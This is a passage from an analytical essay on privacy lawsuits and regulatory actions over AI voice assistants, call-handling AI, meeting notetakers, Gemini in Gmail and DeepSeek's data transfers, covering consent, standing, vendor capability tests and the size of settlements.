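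Under the Siri settlement, owners could claim up to $20 each for at most five devices if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. Owners who hadn't noticed being recorded could not honestly swear to this, so the settlement had no way to pay them.

### Google Assistant and people who never signed up

The Google Assistant suit concerns the same kind of mistake, which the same court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* calls a "False Accept". In a False Accept, a device detects its wake phrase when nobody has said it, then records audio and sends it to Google's servers. The plaintiffs allege that Google used such recordings to improve its speech recognition and disclosed some to outside reviewers, contrary to its privacy policy. Google denies all the allegations, and the notice states that the court has not decided who is right.

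Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Unlike the Siri settlement, this one expressly covers members of a user's household, who may never have accepted Google's terms. But the money goes mainly to buyers. A claimant gets four points for each eligible Google device, up to three, but only one point for having been recorded or had a recording disclosed. A person who bought three speakers could receive twelve times as much as a flatmate the speakers recorded.

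Bloomberg Law's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement preliminary approval on 19 March and scheduled the final hearing for 1 October. There appears to be no news yet of her final decision.

### Whether the vendor could use the data for itself

In the voice assistant cases, the company that made the device also received the recording. In many newer cases, a business hires an AI company to handle its calls, and courts applying California's wiretap law must decide whether the AI company is a third party or only the business's tool.

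Some judges ask whether the vendor used the conversation for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it was capable of doing so.

*Ambriz v. Google* is the best-known example of the capability test. Misael Ambriz phoned Verizon's customer service, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, software that can talk to callers itself or assist a human agent during the call. The court dismissed the suit in June 2024, in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* that let Ambriz try again, and allowed an amended version to continue on 10 February 2025. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the judge followed an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, under which an AI vendor can be an outsider if it could use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

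The case is at an early stage, and Google has asked the court to dismiss the latest version, partly over consent. According to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Google cannot rely on consent from the privacy policies of the companies that people were calling. This is a good argument by Faden and Beauchamp's standard, because a caller may not know that Google is involved.

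The capability test helps callers, who cannot see what a vendor does with a recording. But nearly every cloud company is technically able to use the data it processes, so a strict version of the test would treat most of them as eavesdroppers. It is also unclear how much a contractual ban on training would help a vendor, since the vendor would arguably still be capable of using the data. A company using confidential inference would have a better defence, provided the system worked as described. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

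Judges can avoid some of this difficulty when the vendor does use conversations for its own purposes. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer phoned Domino's and gave her order and payment details to another company's AI assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the judge adopted the capability test but also pointed to ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described a "self-learning system" that processed millions of live conversations each month. The judge let the suit continue, and ConverseNow's own publicity served as evidence against it, much as Susser hopes privacy notices can.

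Otter.ai faces a similar accusation over its Notetaker, which records and transcribes online meetings. The plaintiffs say Otter does so without first getting everyone's consent. Their wider complaint, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), is that Otter collects people's conversations and trains its AI on them. Otter replied that nobody had suffered a concrete injury, but Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded", according to Miller's *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (2026).

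Later in August 2026, Lee let the main wiretapping claims continue, along with a voice data claim under an Illinois law on biometrics, such as fingerprints and voiceprints. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter's alleged use of conversations for its own models supported treating it as an outsider to those conversations. Lee dismissed the computer hacking claims. She also found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The ruling did not decide what Otter actually did with the recordings.

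A January 2026 ruling in Illinois, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, reached the opposite result. The judge dismissed a suit over AI on business calls, though the plaintiff could try again. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the judge distinguished monitoring a call to provide the service itself from cases in which a company had used intercepted conversations for a separate business purpose, such as targeted advertising. Nissenbaum's theory would support a similar distinction.

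### Gemini in Gmail and the problem of showing harm

*Thele v. Google* is the closest case to the "Summarise" button. The plaintiffs allege that in October 2025 Google turned on Gemini's "Smart features" by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, after previously asking users to opt in. The setting's wording, as quoted in the National Law Review, still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". If the allegation is right, this wording described consent that some users had never given, because they had not turned the setting on themselves.

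Google denied wrongdoing and argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any communication that Gemini had accessed. On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit for lack of standing, meaning that the plaintiffs had not shown enough personal harm to bring it. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Wise looked for signs that Gemini had used the plaintiffs' data, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions, and found none in the complaint.

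Wise also refused to consider ordering Google to change its practices, because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. Wen, whose law firm defends companies in such cases, reads the decision as requiring plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do.

This is a sensible rule for keeping speculative suits out of court, and Gmail messages were already on Google's servers before Gemini read them. But the rule is hard to satisfy when software can process a user's emails without showing any sign of it. White had allowed for a similar difficulty in the Siri case, once the owners could describe accidental recordings of their own. Siri gave those owners an alert they could describe, but Gmail users get nothing equivalent. A log of each email Gemini had read would give users similar evidence, and would also let Google show if Gemini had read none.

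*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) had predicted this kind of trouble. It argues that *Popa*, an appeals ruling on the tracking of website visitors, could end suits based only on what a vendor is able to do, because the ruling denied standing where routine tracking had collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private. The prediction fits *Thele*, where the plaintiffs could point only to a default setting, but not the Otter case, where they could point to meetings that Otter had recorded. Lee found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

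Wise allowed the Gmail users to amend their complaint, and they had done so by 18 August. They now accuse Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan private emails, messages and video chats, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The question of consent remains undecided.

### What two regulators did

Regulators don't have to show that a company harmed them personally, and they can demand answers that users cannot get. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete some data when parents asked. The FTC relied on children's privacy law and the general ban on deception, since Amazon had assured people that they could delete recordings. It also alleged that Amazon had improved Alexa using data it should not have kept.

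Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and change its practices. The resulting order, which a court approved in July 2023, bars Amazon from using voice data to improve its products after someone has asked for the data to be deleted. Nobody disputed that Alexa sends recordings to Amazon's servers. The FTC objected to how Amazon handled them afterwards, which a notice about cloud processing would not have covered.

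DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. In April, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that the company had sent users' personal data to firms in China and the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

The regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent the text of people's prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator considered sending the prompts unnecessary for this, and DeepSeek stopped on 10 April. The regulator recommended destroying the prompts already sent.

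The DeepSeek case is the strongest evidence of an undisclosed transfer among the seven, because the regulator obtained the company's explanation and still found a breach. The finding came about three months after the app's launch. A user who read DeepSeek's policy in January could not have learned from it where her prompt went.

### The size of the payments

Apple reported revenue of about $391 billion for its 2024 financial year, so the $95 million it paid over Siri recordings was 0.024% of its annual sales, or a little over two hours' worth. The sum was roughly nine hours of Apple's profit, which was about $94 billion that year. OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* incorrectly puts it at about two days of net profit. Amazon's $25 million penalty equalled about 23 minutes of its 2023 revenue.

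These comparisons don't establish that the amounts were wrong, even though they make the payments look trivial. Accidental Siri recordings probably earned Apple little, and a company may change a feature to avoid bad publicity or years of litigation. A better comparison is with what Apple risked by going to trial, which the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated at up to $1.5 billion, according to OpenClassActions. The lawyers had an interest in a high estimate, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing that much would be worth $150 million to avoid.

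### Conduct that never reaches a court

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often companies send data without telling people. Five of the seven matters went to the same federal court in northern California, where several large technology companies are based. The fixed damages under California's wiretap law attract lawyers to weak cases as well as strong ones. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies facing these suits, says plaintiffs' firms have "aggressively weaponized" old laws, and welcomes a June ruling for Papa John's in a suit over recorded calls. Suits may rise because lawyers have changed their minds about what they can win.

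Transfers that users aren't told about are also less likely to lead to lawsuits. The Siri case depended on a newspaper report about the contractors, and Otter's plaintiffs knew about the meetings. If an app sent notes to an unnamed server and deleted them after producing a summary, its users would probably have no evidence to show a judge. A lack of lawsuits against such an app would therefore be very weak evidence about where it sends data.

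Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. Apple and the Siri plaintiffs exchanged documents during more than five years of litigation, and their settlement left in place a court order on returning or destroying material produced under seal. Apple's records might have shown how often Siri activated by accident and how many of the resulting recordings contractors heard. The settlement paid device owners but did not require Apple to publish either number.
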